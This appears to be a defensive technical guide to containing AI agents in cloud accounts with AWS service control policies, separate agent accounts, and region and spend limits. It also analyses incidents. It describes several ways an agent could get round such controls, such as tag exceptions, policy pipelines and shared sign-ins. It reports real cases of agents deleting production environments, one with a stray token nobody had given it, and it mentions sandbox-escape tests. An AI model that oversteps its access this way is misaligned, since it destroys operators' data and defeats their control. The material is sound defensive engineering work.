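The second request is less obvious because the agent never asks for a deletion. Some template changes, such as renaming the database, cause CloudFormation to create a replacement and then delete the original. AWS's *Forward access sessions* explains that when one service calls another on a principal's behalf, the second service checks that principal's permissions again. RDS therefore applies the SCP to the deletion. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*, the agent can also pass CloudFormation a different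 role to act with. Doing so doesn't avoid the ban on deletion, because the ban covers every ordinary role in the account except HumanDeletion, and ProtectExemptRole stops the agent from passing that one.

The old database survives, but the update may have connected the web shop to the new one, which is empty. The SCP has prevented data loss but not the outage. A CloudFormation stack policy can forbid the replacement itself, as long as the agent can't edit that policy.

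In the third request, the agent lowers the target size of an Auto Scaling group, a set of servers that AWS enlarges or shrinks with demand. AWS then terminates the surplus machines through a service-linked role, which SCPs don't restrict. SCPs do cover ordinary service roles, which a customer creates for a service to use. The company therefore has to block the agent's request to Auto Scaling. Auto Scaling exposes a group's minimum size as a condition key, so an SCP can deny updates that set the minimum to zero. The company would also have to deny deletion of the group.

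### How exceptions weaken the rule

The ban on destructive actions doesn't restrict HumanDeletion, so it is only as strong as the controls on that role. AdministratorAccess includes permission to assume roles, but the target role's trust policy also has to admit the caller. This one admits a single person, who must use multi-factor authentication (MFA):

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
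    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:user/oncall-dba"
  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "true" }
  }
}
```

The user belongs to a separate security account. If the user were in the production account, the agent could use its administrator permissions to create an access key and register a new MFA device for that user.

ProtectExemptRole then keeps the agent from rewriting the trust policy. It resembles a statement in AWS's managed SCPs, with iam:PassRole added. It needs to include iam:CreateRole because the exemption applies in every production account, even if HumanDeletion doesn't exist there yet. Otherwise, an agent in a new account could create a role with that name and a trust policy of the agent's choosing. The sample in AWS's *Get more out of service control policies in a multi-account environment* protects an existing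 role in much the same way but leaves out role creation, so it wouldn't be enough here. The company should set up both protected roles before an account enters the production OU. It could do this in a "nursery" OU, which Securosis describes as a common arrangement where companies prepare new accounts under looser SCPs.

None of this helps if a person assumes the HumanDeletion role in a terminal where an agent is running, because the agent can use the same session.

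Tags make weaker exceptions. Suppose the company lets teams delete databases tagged "lifetime: temporary". An agent could put that tag on the production database and then delete it. In an earlier example of a different rule, AWS exempted principals by tag, and AWS now warns that incorrect tags made that approach risky. If the company keeps its tag exception, it needs this statement as well:

```json
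{
  "Sid": "ProtectLifetimeTag",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:AddTagsToResource", "rds:RemoveTagsFromResource"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAnyValue:StringEqualsIgnoreCase": { "aws:TagKeys": "lifetime" },
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/RoleAdmin"
    }
  }
}
```

The test ignores case because AWS does when it matches condition key names. If the test were case-sensitive, an agent might get around the statement with a tag called "Lifetime". The statement also prevents teams from marking a new database as temporary themselves, because RDS checks the tagging permission when someone creates a database with tags.

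The third weak point is the pipeline that deploys the SCPs. Many companies keep their policies in a code repository, and a pipeline applies each approved change. An agent that can use the pipeline's role, or get a change into the repository, can add itself to the exceptions. If the pipeline runs in a delegated administrator account, an SCP on that account can reserve policy changes for it:

```json
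{
  "Sid": "OnlyPipelineEditsPolicies",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "organizations:UpdatePolicy",
    "organizations:DeletePolicy",
    "organizations:AttachPolicy",
    "organizations:DetachPolicy",
    "organizations:DisablePolicyType"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/PolicyPipeline"
    }
  }
}
```

ProtectExemptRole has to cover this account too. In the management account neither statement would have any effect.

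The pipeline role's trust policy needs the same care as HumanDeletion's. Pipelines on GitHub often identify themselves to AWS with a token from GitHub, and Gebala warns that a trust policy without a check on the token's "sub" field, which names the repository, can admit any repository on GitHub. This condition admits only the main branch of one:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
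    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example/cloud-policies:ref:refs/heads/main"
  }
}
```

GitHub should also require a person's approval for changes to that branch, because automated checks can't fully replace human review. AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer for SCPs, including a feature that checks whether a new version of a policy is more permissive than the old one. But Towards the Cloud found that the interfaces for that feature list only identity and resource policies, and it advises reviewing SCP changes manually.

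### Testing before production

Past activity is the cheapest evidence of what a new rule will break. AWS keeps last-accessed data, which shows when the principals in an account last tried to use each service. It helps with a rule that blocks an entire service, but the fact that someone used RDS yesterday doesn't reveal whether they deleted anything. CloudTrail records individual calls, and this query finds the successful RDS deletions along with the roles behind them:

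```sql
SELECT eventtime, eventname,
       useridentity.sessioncontext.sessionissuer.arn AS role
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE eventsource = 'rds.amazonaws.com'
  AND eventname LIKE 'Delete%'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
```

The SCP would have stopped every action in the results that came from a role other than HumanDeletion. The search should go back far enough to include monthly and yearly jobs. The names in the log don't always match those in policies. For example, permanently deleting an old copy of a file appears as DeleteObject, although the permission is s3:DeleteObjectVersion. CloudTrail records this deletion only if the company has turned on data event logging.

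The next step is to test the rule in AWS's policy simulator, which has supported SCPs with conditions since July 2026. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, tested a draft SCP that denied everything outside the Tokyo region. Akaike supplied the policies for each level of the organization, including FullAWSAccess, and specified a region for each simulated request. The simulator returned "explicitDeny" for Virginia and "allowed" for Tokyo.

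The production policy needs a similar pair of tests, one with the agent's role as aws:PrincipalArn and one with HumanDeletion. The simulator doesn't fill in that key automatically, according to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, and the web console can't set a key that appears only in an SCP. The tester should therefore use the command line. Without a value for the key, the simulator may report that even HumanDeletion can't delete anything.

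The simulator ignores resource control policies and evaluates only the actions the tester names. It can confirm that the SCP blocks DeleteDBInstance, but it won't show that a template update leads to that call.

SCPs have no audit-only mode that logs violations without blocking them, but some other guardrails do. A Kubernetes binding can record failures in the audit log, and Google Cloud has dry-run modes for organization policies and VPC Service Controls, although neither Google Cloud mode is much use against deletion. On AWS, the closest equivalent is the dry-run option on many EC2 commands. If the terminate command is run under an agent's role with that option, EC2 returns whether the role has permission, without terminating the server.

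The policy then needs a trial on real accounts. AWS strongly recommends against attaching an SCP to the root without thorough testing, and suggests creating a separate OU and moving accounts into it one at a time. The trial OU should contain a throwaway database. The team should check that the agent can't delete it, that HumanDeletion can, and that a normal deployment still works. Towards the Cloud then moves development accounts first, followed by staging and finally production, and watches each account through its usual deployments and batch jobs before moving the next.

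AWS (2026) added the policy identifier to error messages, which helps during the rollout to distinguish refusals by the new SCP from those by older SCPs on the same path. Developers in a member account generally can't open the policy to see why it blocked them, so it helps to publish a list of each SCP's identifier, purpose and owner. Some EC2 calls return an encoded message, and Gebala recommends giving developers permission to decode it.

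### When the rule blocks the wrong work

The most drastic mistake is to deny actions without leaving an Allow in place. A Securosis author did this in a set of test accounts when service control policies were new, and reports that everything broke instantly. The author had read that these policies create guardrails and wrongly concluded that they only add restrictions.

The production policy is more likely to fail without anyone noticing. When CloudFormation can't finish creating a group of resources, it normally deletes those it has already made. If one of them is a database, the SCP blocks the deletion, and the company keeps paying for an unused database until someone removes it with HumanDeletion. Using the condition key aws:CalledVia to exempt all calls that come through CloudFormation would avoid this, but the agent could then delete any database that CloudFormation manages by removing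 it from the template.

A misspelled role name in the exemption is also hard to notice, because agents and applications keep working as before. People discover the mistake only when they urgently need to delete something and HumanDeletion doesn't work.

An administrator in the management account can reverse any of these mistakes. Towards the Cloud advises keeping an emergency identity in that account, protected by MFA, and testing it once a year. There are three ways to undo the damage:

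| Remedy | Whom it affects | What it leaves unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the faulty statement | Every account under the policy | Only the actions removed from the statement |
| Detach the SCP from the OU | Every account in that OU | Everything that the SCP protected |
| Move one account to another OU | That account | Everything that the old OU's SCPs protected, unless the new OU has the same ones |

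Editing the SCP is usually the safest remedy, and moving an account is useful when only one team is blocked. Detaching the SCP is quickest, but an agent that has been retrying a blocked deletion may succeed as soon as it is detached, so whoever detaches it should stop the agents first.

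## Separate accounts for agents, with region and spending limits

The production policy in the previous section had to list every way of destroying data, and an agent could use any that the policy's author missed. An agent in a separate account, by contrast, can reach only what somebody has opened to it. AWS calls accounts the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud, and according to its *Dedicated accounts structure*, one account has no access to another by default.

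### Deleting a production bucket from another account

A request from one account to a resource in another needs permission on both sides. If A is everything that the agent's own account permits, and B is everything that the other account permits the agent, then

permitted cross-account actions = A ∩ B

AdministratorAccess gives an agent the broadest permissions its own account can grant, but it doesn't change what another account allows. If the other account has granted nothing, every request to it fails.

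Suppose the company gives an agent its own account, 111111111111, and AdministratorAccess there. The web shop's files are in a bucket called "shop-production" in account 222222222222. The agent concludes that the bucket is left over from an old test and tries to delete it. S3 deletes only empty buckets, so the agent has to delete the files first. At this point no bucket policy gives other accounts access, so the agent can't read or delete the files.

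Later, a team wants the agent to write reports to the bucket. It attaches a policy based on an example in AWS's guide to cross-account requests:

```json
{
  "Sid": "AgentWritesReports",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/Agent"
  },
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-production/*",
  "Action": ["s3:PutObject*", "s3:GetObject*"]
}
```

The results, assuming that no SCP or RCP interferes, are:

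| Request | No grant | The grant above | A grant of s3:* on the bucket and its files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Overwrite a file | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete a file | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Delete the bucket once it is empty | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The second column still allows data loss. Without versioning, overwriting a file destroys its old contents. The pattern s3:PutObject* also covers s3:PutObjectTagging, so the agent could tag a file to match an existing expiry rule, which would then delete it.

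The policy names a single role, but this restricts the agent very little because an administrator in account 111111111111 can change the trust policy of any ordinary role there and then assume it. The company should therefore treat a grant to any principal in the agent's account as a grant to the agent.

A production role whose trust policy admits the agent gives it broader access than a bucket policy does. Once the agent assumes that role, it is a production principal and can do whatever the role and the production OU's policies permit. Token Security, a security vendor, says companies usually lock down their production accounts and leave sandbox accounts looser. If production trusts a role in a sandbox, anyone who takes over the sandbox role can also get into production.

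### Azure subscriptions and Google Cloud projects

In AWS, policies set above an account can only take permissions away. Azure and Google Cloud also pass down permissions granted at higher levels, so an agent can gain access to a separate subscription or project even if nobody has changed the settings there.

| | AWS account | Azure subscription | Google Cloud project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a grant made higher in the tree reach inside? | No | Yes, a role on a management group | Yes, a role on a folder or the organization |
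| What does an agent from elsewhere need? | A grant in both accounts | A role on the target or anything above it | A role on the target or anything above it |
| What keeps the agent out? | The absence of a grant on either side | Assigning its roles at its own subscription or lower | The same, or a principal access boundary |

Suppose the company creates a subscription for agents next to its production subscription, under one management group. To save time, an engineer makes the agent a Contributor on the management group. The agent can now delete production databases, even though the two subscriptions are separate. AWS has no such shortcut, because an administrator can't attach a grant to an OU.

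An AWS organization's management account can get into its member accounts. When a company creates a member account, AWS Organizations adds an administrator role that the management account can assume. Accounts invited to join don't get this role unless the company creates it. The management account can also open short root sessions in member accounts for certain tasks. An agent with broad permissions in the management account could use either route to get into production.

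### An organization with accounts for agents

AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends grouping accounts by the controls they need and not by who reports to whom, with production under its own OUs. Agents' accounts need much the same controls as each other, so they suit an OU of their own. AWS's *Basic organization* has a similar arrangement for experiments, a Sandbox OU whose accounts have no connection to one another. For the example company, the tree could look like this:

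```text
Management account       (no applications and no agents)
├── Security OU          log archive, security tools
├── Infrastructure OU    networks, deployment pipelines
├── Production OU        web shop
└── Agents OU
    ├── Standing OU      one account for each permanent agent
    └── Tasks OU         short-lived accounts
```

The production OU keeps the SCP that blocks destructive actions. The Agents OU doesn't need that SCP, because agents there should be free to create and delete resources. The Agents OU does need a region rule, a spending control and a rule that stops accounts from leaving the organization. The log archive should hold copies of the agents' logs in storage that nobody can alter, so that an agent with full rights in its own account can't erase the record of what it did.

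A short-lived account also limits how long a mistake can last. AWS uses this pattern in a public service that gives people free accounts for workshop exercises. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Free Sandbox Environments for Workshops* (2026) reports that an account is ready within 15 minutes. *AWS Builder Centre expands with free sandbox workshops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AWS removes the account and everything in it after eight hours. Each person can request only one account a week, so companies can't use the service to run agents, but they can copy the design.

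A company that builds its own version will probably keep a pool of empty accounts and wipe each one after a task, which is quicker than opening and closing accounts. This creates two risks. First, the program that wipes the accounts has to be able to delete everything, so its role should exist only in the Tasks OU. Second, a reused account keeps its number. If someone gives account 111111111111 access in a production bucket's policy for Monday's task, the agent working in the same account on Tuesday can also use the bucket, because wiping the account doesn't change the bucket's policy.

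### What the accounts still share

Separate accounts seldom contain everything an application depends on. AWS's monthly digest *ICYMI* (2026) describes how Pinterest moved from a single AWS account to many and centralized its networking in the same project. An agent can harm production through shared infrastructure such as networking, even without access to the production accounts.

The deployment pipeline is the most direct route into production. It has its own role there and deploys whatever reaches the right branch of the code repository, so an agent that can merge a change to that branch doesn't need an AWS credential.

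A mistake in a shared network account can break applications in other accounts. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments*, an article on AWS's community site, works through an outage in which a service in one production account can't reach a database in another. The connection fails because someone deleted a route in the central network account 15 minutes earlier, although both production accounts are in order. An agent cleaning up the network account could cause the same failure in every application that depends on it.

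Deleting an agent's resources can leave behind DNS records that still point to them. Suppose "reports.example.com" points to a website in an agent's account, and the agent deletes the website when its task ends. If the website's address comes from a namespace that all AWS customers share, an outsider may be able to claim that address and show visitors anything under the company's name. AWS's digest calls this subdomain takeover and describes a way to find such records. Short-lived accounts make them more likely, so the cleanup should cover DNS records as well.

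The identity system can undo this separation completely. Companies often have staff sign in to all their accounts through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff. A coding assistant that can use a developer's sign-in can open a session in any account the developer can, including production. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends tagging agents' roles and attaching an SCP that stops tagged principals from assuming roles meant for people.

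An agent that is an administrator in its account could get around the tag by creating another role without it. An SCP on the Agents OU can prevent this by blocking everyone there from assuming roles in other accounts, apart from a few named ones. Neither SCP helps if the agent can use the developer's own sign-in, so the agent has to run where it can't use that sign-in.

### Agents that need to work on production

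An operations agent has to see production to find out why the web shop is slow, so complete isolation doesn't work for this kind of agent. The company has to decide how much access to allow it across the account boundary.

AWS re:Post recommends placing AWS's DevOps Agent, which investigates outages, in a separate account and giving it a read-only role in each production account it has to examine. The role's trust policy lets the AWS service assume the role only when it acts for one particular "agent space", the container for a group of investigations. A developer with access to the agent's account therefore can't simply assume the production role. When the agent finds a cause, it writes a repair plan that includes steps for undoing the repair, and a person carries out the plan.

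Read-only access can expose passwords and keys, because configuration and logs often contain them. The article therefore goes too far when it says that adding shared network and log accounts to several agent spaces is "NOT a security concern" because the role can only read. Its other advice is more careful. It recommends an agent space for each service, partly because the agent can use every connected account in any investigation, and separate spaces for production and pre-production.

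Some agents are useful only if they can make changes. A company can still choose how:

| Access to production | What the agent can do | What a mistake can damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only role | Investigate and propose | Nothing directly, but it may expose secrets |
| Read-only role and a pipeline with human review | Submit a change | Whatever the reviewer lets through |
| Role for a few repairs | Restart a server, for example | Whatever those repairs affect |
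| Broad role in the production account | Anything that guardrails don't block | Nearly everything in the account |

The stricter designs slow down repairs, which matters most in an outage at night. Restarting a server is easy to recover from, so a company can reasonably permit it in advance. Waiting for a person is usually worth the delay when the repair is hard to recover from, such as replacing a database.

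### Region rules in AWS's managed policies

An agent with its own account can still create resources in regions where nobody at the company would look. Preventing this takes a detailed rule, as in AWS's policies for the new sign-up experience it is releasing to a limited number of customers.

AWS organizes that experience into projects, each of which is an AWS account plus settings for sharing it. (They have nothing to do with Google Cloud's projects.) All of one owner's projects form an organization, and AWS manages its SCPs and RCPs. The customer has a selected region, where most resources go. The main region statement, shortened here, is called RegionFloor:

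```json
{
  "Sid": "RegionFloor",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "(13 more actions for using AI models)"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:RequestedRegion": [
        "unspecified",
        "us-east-1",
        "SELECTED-REGION",
        "us-west-2"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

It denies every request to a region that isn't on the list, except requests to use AI models. Two American regions, us-east-1 in Virginia and us-west-2 in Oregon, are on the list whatever the customer selected, because some global AWS services receive their requests there. IAM, the DNS service Route 53 and CloudFront all use us-east-1.

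Listing those regions would by itself let an agent start servers in them. AWS therefore adds a statement for each, which denies everything in that region except a list of global services and supporting calls. For a customer whose selected region is neither of the two, the combined effect is:

| Request | Selected region | us-east-1 | us-west-2 | Any other region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a server | Not denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
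| Delete a group of logs | Not denied | Not denied | Denied | Denied |
| Schedule the deletion of an encryption key | Not denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Call a model on Bedrock | Not denied | Not denied | Not denied | Not denied |

If the customer selects us-east-1 or us-west-2 as its home region, AWS presumably leaves out the statement for that region, because it would block most services there.

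The exemptions for global services are unavoidable, but they let an agent with AdministratorAccess delete the web shop's DNS records or its roles, because every action in IAM, Route 53 and CloudFront is exempt in us-east-1. AWS narrows the exemption for its firewall service with a further statement. Firewalls for CloudFront need us-east-1, so the policy exempts the whole firewall service there, then denies the four calls that would attach a firewall to ordinary regional resources, detach it from them or list those resources.

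Model calls are exempt everywhere because Bedrock can pass a request to another region with spare capacity, and a deny there would make the request fail. Under these rules, the text an agent sends to a model can therefore leave the selected region. The rules also don't reduce what an agent can spend on models.

A region rule of this kind blocks reading and deleting resources as well as creating them. It protects old resources in unlisted regions from agents but also hides them from agents. If somebody left a server running in Singapore before the rule took effect, an agent looking for waste can't find it or shut it down. AWS re:Post warns that the DevOps Agent can't investigate in denied regions and suggests exempting any role whose name starts with "DevOpsAgentRole-". The exemption in its sample covers all actions, so it is safe only if those roles are read-only and nobody else can create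 a role with that prefix. Exempting only read actions would be more restrictive.

### Location rules on Azure and Google Cloud

On Azure, a company can assign the built-in "Allowed locations" policy, which has the deny effect, to a management group. The policy skips resources whose location is "global", so the company doesn't have to maintain a list of exempt global services as it does on AWS. A second built-in policy covers the locations of resource groups.

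Google Cloud's organization policy constraint on resource locations limits where people and agents can create new resources. An administrator can list individual regions or use groups that Google maintains, such as all locations in the United States. Like most new constraints, it does not affect existing resources.

Neither rule stops an agent from deleting a database in a forbidden region, because both restrict where resources may be located and don't check deletions. AWS's rule restricts which regions requests may go to, so it protects more, but it also breaks more when somebody forgets an exemption.

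### What a spend limit stops

An agent can also do harm by overusing resources it is allowed to use. In AWS's new experience, a project's owner can set a monthly spend limit. The limit must be at least $20, or higher if the project already uses more, and AWS counts costs before applying tax or credits. When the project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources.

The owner can also turn on earlier controls:

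| When AWS expects the project to reach the limit in | Control |
| --- | --- |
| About 7 days | Nobody can create new resources |
| About 5 days | AWS pauses idle servers, databases and model endpoints |
| About 4 days | AWS pauses the most expensive active resources |

AWS enforces part of this through SCPs that it attaches as the project nears its limit. The longest blocks the creation of resources across dozens of services. Three shorter ones block the use of Bedrock models, Lambda functions and SageMaker endpoints, which also serve AI models.

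Suppose a project has a limit of $600 and normally costs $20 a day: $10 for servers, $5 for running a database, $1 for the database's storage and $4 for Bedrock. After ten days it has spent $200. Then an agent gets stuck in a loop, and the cost of Bedrock rises to $104 a day.

| Denies in force | Cost per day | Time until the remaining $400 runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $120 | 3.3 days |
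| Creating resources | $120 | 3.3 days |
| Creating resources and using Bedrock | $16 | 25 days |

Denying creation saves nothing here because the agent isn't creating anything. Denying Bedrock brings the total for a 30-day month to $520. If the loop runs for a full day before AWS attaches the deny, the total is $624, so the project still reaches its limit before the month ends.

The creation deny also has gaps. It doesn't include any S3 actions, so an agent can keep creating buckets and filling them. It blocks new databases and disks but not rds:ModifyDBInstance or ec2:ModifyVolume, which the agent could use to enlarge existing ones. It blocks new services on ECS, AWS's container service, but not ecs:RunTask, which starts containers without a service. AWS warns that automatic scaling may be unable to add servers under this control, which is surprising because service-linked roles are exempt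 from SCPs. A team that depends on automatic scaling should test whether it still works.

SCPs that deny use restrict only principals in the project's account. When a file arriving in S3 triggers a Lambda function, AWS's own service calls the function, and an SCP doesn't restrict that service. This may be why AWS also disables the triggers of an expensive function. None of these controls apply to a model that the agent reaches through another company, which bills separately.

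Other costs continue after AWS has paused something:

| What AWS pauses as a top cost | What stops | What continues or is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EC2 server | Computing and disk charges | AWS terminates the server, releases its fixed IP address and charges for snapshots of its disks |
| RDS database | Computing charges | Charges for storage and reserved disk speed; the database restarts after 7 days, and AWS may stop it again |
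| Lambda function | Charges for calls | The code and settings remain |
| Reserved capacity for a Bedrock model | Capacity charges | AWS deletes the capacity and, for a customized model, the model itself |

"Pausing" is therefore partly destructive. An agent that overspends can cause AWS to terminate a server or delete a customized model, even if an SCP denies the agent both actions. The block on creating resources also prevents restoring a database from a snapshot or starting a replacement server until the owner raises the limit. If the project reaches its limit and nobody acts for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

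AWS says spend limits are designed for experiments, learning and sandboxes, and suit production only where a brief pause is acceptable. They fit an account in the Tasks OU much better than the web shop. Only the owner can change a limit, but the owner can remove it or raise it at any time, so an agent must not have the owner's sign-in.

Ordinary AWS organizations don't have spend limits, so companies using them need to build something similar. Alerts alone do not stop spending, according to an AWS re:Post guide to controlling the cost of coding agents. AWS Budgets can attach an SCP when costs pass a threshold, and a company could reuse the text of AWS's deny statements in that SCP. AWS's open-source tool Budget Controls for AWS can stop or delete resources at a threshold. For models, Amazon Bedrock Gateway now lets administrators set dollar limits for users and groups and block spending beyond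 those limits, according to *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026).

### Quotas

AWS also sets quotas on how much of each service an account can use, such as how many servers it can run at once. Each account has its own quotas, so an agent that starts servers in a loop can use up its own account's quota but not the production account's, where the web shop may need extra servers on a busy day.

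Many quotas apply to each region separately, so restricting an agent to fewer regions lowers the total it can use. If a quota allows 20 servers per region, an agent could start 340 servers in an account with 17 regions enabled, but only 20 if a rule limits it to one region.

A quota takes effect immediately, whereas spending controls have to wait for cost data. But a quota limits resources rather than dollars, and it doesn't restrict deletion. An agent may also be able to request an increase. AWS's managed region policy doesn't block these requests because it exempts the whole quota service, so a company that relies on quotas should add a deny on servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease.

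### Keeping the account in the organization

All these limits depend on the account staying in the organization. AWS's managed SCPs enforce this with a statement called BlockOrgEscape, which denies leaving the organization, accepting an invitation and closing the account. It also denies sso:CreateInstance, which could set up a second sign-in system inside the project, with users that the organization's administrators don't manage.

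The company can still use short-lived accounts under the SCP that denies closing accounts. The SCP prevents a member account from being closed from within, but the company can close it from the management account, which SCPs don't restrict.

AWS's managed RCP denies principals from other organizations access to 25 services. It doesn't separate one owner's projects from each other, so a careless bucket policy can still give an agent's project access to the production one.

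A customer who outgrows the new experience can activate what AWS calls advanced features and take over the organization. This changes several of the limits:

| Managed rule | Before activation | After activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denies on leaving the organization and closing the account | Nobody in the project can change them | They stay until the customer edits them |
| Denies on enabling or disabling regions and on billing actions | In force | AWS removes them |
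| Exemptions in us-east-1 | Four encryption key actions, none of which deletes a key | All encryption key actions |
| Spend limits | Available | AWS removes them, and the customer can't create new ones |

The third row means an agent with AdministratorAccess could now schedule encryption keys for deletion in us-east-1, which the earlier version of the region rule blocked. To work in another region, the customer has to add it to RegionFloor. Activation can't be undone, so a customer who wants to keep agents under spend limits should leave the agents' projects in a managed organization and create a separate organization for everything else.

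## What incidents and studies show

Cloud providers document how guardrails should treat a request, but there is much less evidence of how guardrails perform against agents in practice. That evidence comes mostly from incidents companies have publicly described, Anthropic's tests of its own models, and small studies of gateways, which check an agent's tool calls before they take effect.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

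In December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers what they spend, was interrupted in one region. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and linked it to Kiro, AWS's own coding assistant. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

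In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

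The two accounts differ mainly over blame and severity. Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. In an email to Reuters, whose story The Standard carried, a spokesperson called the event "brief" but gave no duration. If Amazon's explanation is right, the role had broader permissions than anyone had intended, an ordinary mistake that guardrails exist to contain.

Whether a service control policy (SCP) would have contained the outage depends on what Kiro deleted, which neither side has disclosed. Suppose the service had run in an ordinary customer account under the production policy described earlier. That policy blocks direct requests to destroy data or terminate servers, but it does not stop an agent from deleting a load balancer, a Lambda function or a container service. An agent could therefore take down an environment built from those parts without losing any data. To prevent the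 outage, the SCP would also have to deny those deletions without exempting the engineer's role.

Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access. Review may catch an overly broad role before anyone uses it, but it doesn't limit what the role can do once approved. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers agents' access.

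The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a later series of incidents at Amazon. Internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". This supports using guardrails even if AI had nothing to do with the error.

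### The PocketOS deletion

The second case involves a credential that nobody had given the agent for its task. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how PocketOS, Crane's company, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where it tests software before release. When two credentials didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a Railway token and found one in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume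 without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the token and the lack of any way to undo the deletion. It adds that the token had Railway's broadest scope, which covers everything in the customer's account. Crane had complained that tokens had no useful scopes, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones for a workspace or a project. Both descriptions are partly right, according to The Daily WTF, because a project token reaches only one environment but can do anything there. Even a project token created to change production domains could therefore have deleted production volumes.

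Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. Abdelwahab later said that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data again.

At the time, Railway had a feature called Guardrails that let workspace administrators disable certain actions for other members. It offered only two rules, one against creating public domains and one against opening public network connections, and neither covered deletion.

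PocketOS therefore had no organization-level rule it could have used to block the request, though on AWS it would have had several. Suppose the agent had found a long-lived access key with AdministratorAccess in an AWS member account. The table compares that case with the Cost Explorer interruption, assuming each rule was already in place.

| Guardrail | Cost Explorer | PocketOS, if it had run on AWS |
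| --- | --- | --- |
| SCP that denies deletion to everyone except one role | Works if it covers what Kiro deleted and the engineer wasn't using the exempt role | Works, because the key doesn't belong to the exempt role |
| Permission boundary that rules out deletion, on a role for agents | Works only if Kiro uses that role | No effect, because the key belongs to another principal |
| Deny on calls that come through AWS's MCP servers | Depends on the route Kiro took | No effect, because the agent called the interface directly |
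| Separate accounts for staging and production | No effect if the engineers let Kiro work in the production account | Works only if the key has no access to production |

The PocketOS column supports rules that cover every principal, because the agent used a key that wasn't its own. The SCP would also have to protect snapshots and backups, since deleting the PocketOS volume made its backups unavailable.

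Railway chose to delay deletions rather than ban them. On May 1 it announced that volumes deleted through its API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for volumes deleted in the dashboard (Railway, 2026). A delay applies to every token and doesn't require a list of exceptions. It helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, as PocketOS did when Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The application still stops working until the data is restored, so a delay protects better against data loss than against outages.

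The table's results are inferred from how AWS evaluates policies, because neither incident shows a guardrail blocking a real agent. Companies have little reason to publicize a deletion that a guardrail blocked. There appears to be no sound survey of how many organizations use SCPs, resource control policies (RCPs) or their equivalents, so it is hard to judge how many are exposed to the same mistakes.

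### Sandbox escapes in Anthropic's tests

The PocketOS agent reached beyond the environment it was working in. Anthropic tests its models for a related tendency to escape from sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company's new Claude Mythos 5.2 model was less prone to do so in controlled tests.

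Controlled tests can't measure how often agents in production get a chance to escape. A company that keeps keys off its developers' machines gives its agents fewer chances than one that leaves keys in configuration files.

Even a low rate matters to a company that runs many agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents had 100 sessions with a stray credential within reach, and that the chance of using it was 3% in each session, independently of the others. The chance of at least one use would be

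1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A better-behaved model therefore doesn't remove the need for a rule that still applies when the agent finds another key.

### Which actions a gateway can check

Many companies place controls closer to the agent, using a gateway that inspects tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure how much of an agent's activity such a gateway covers.

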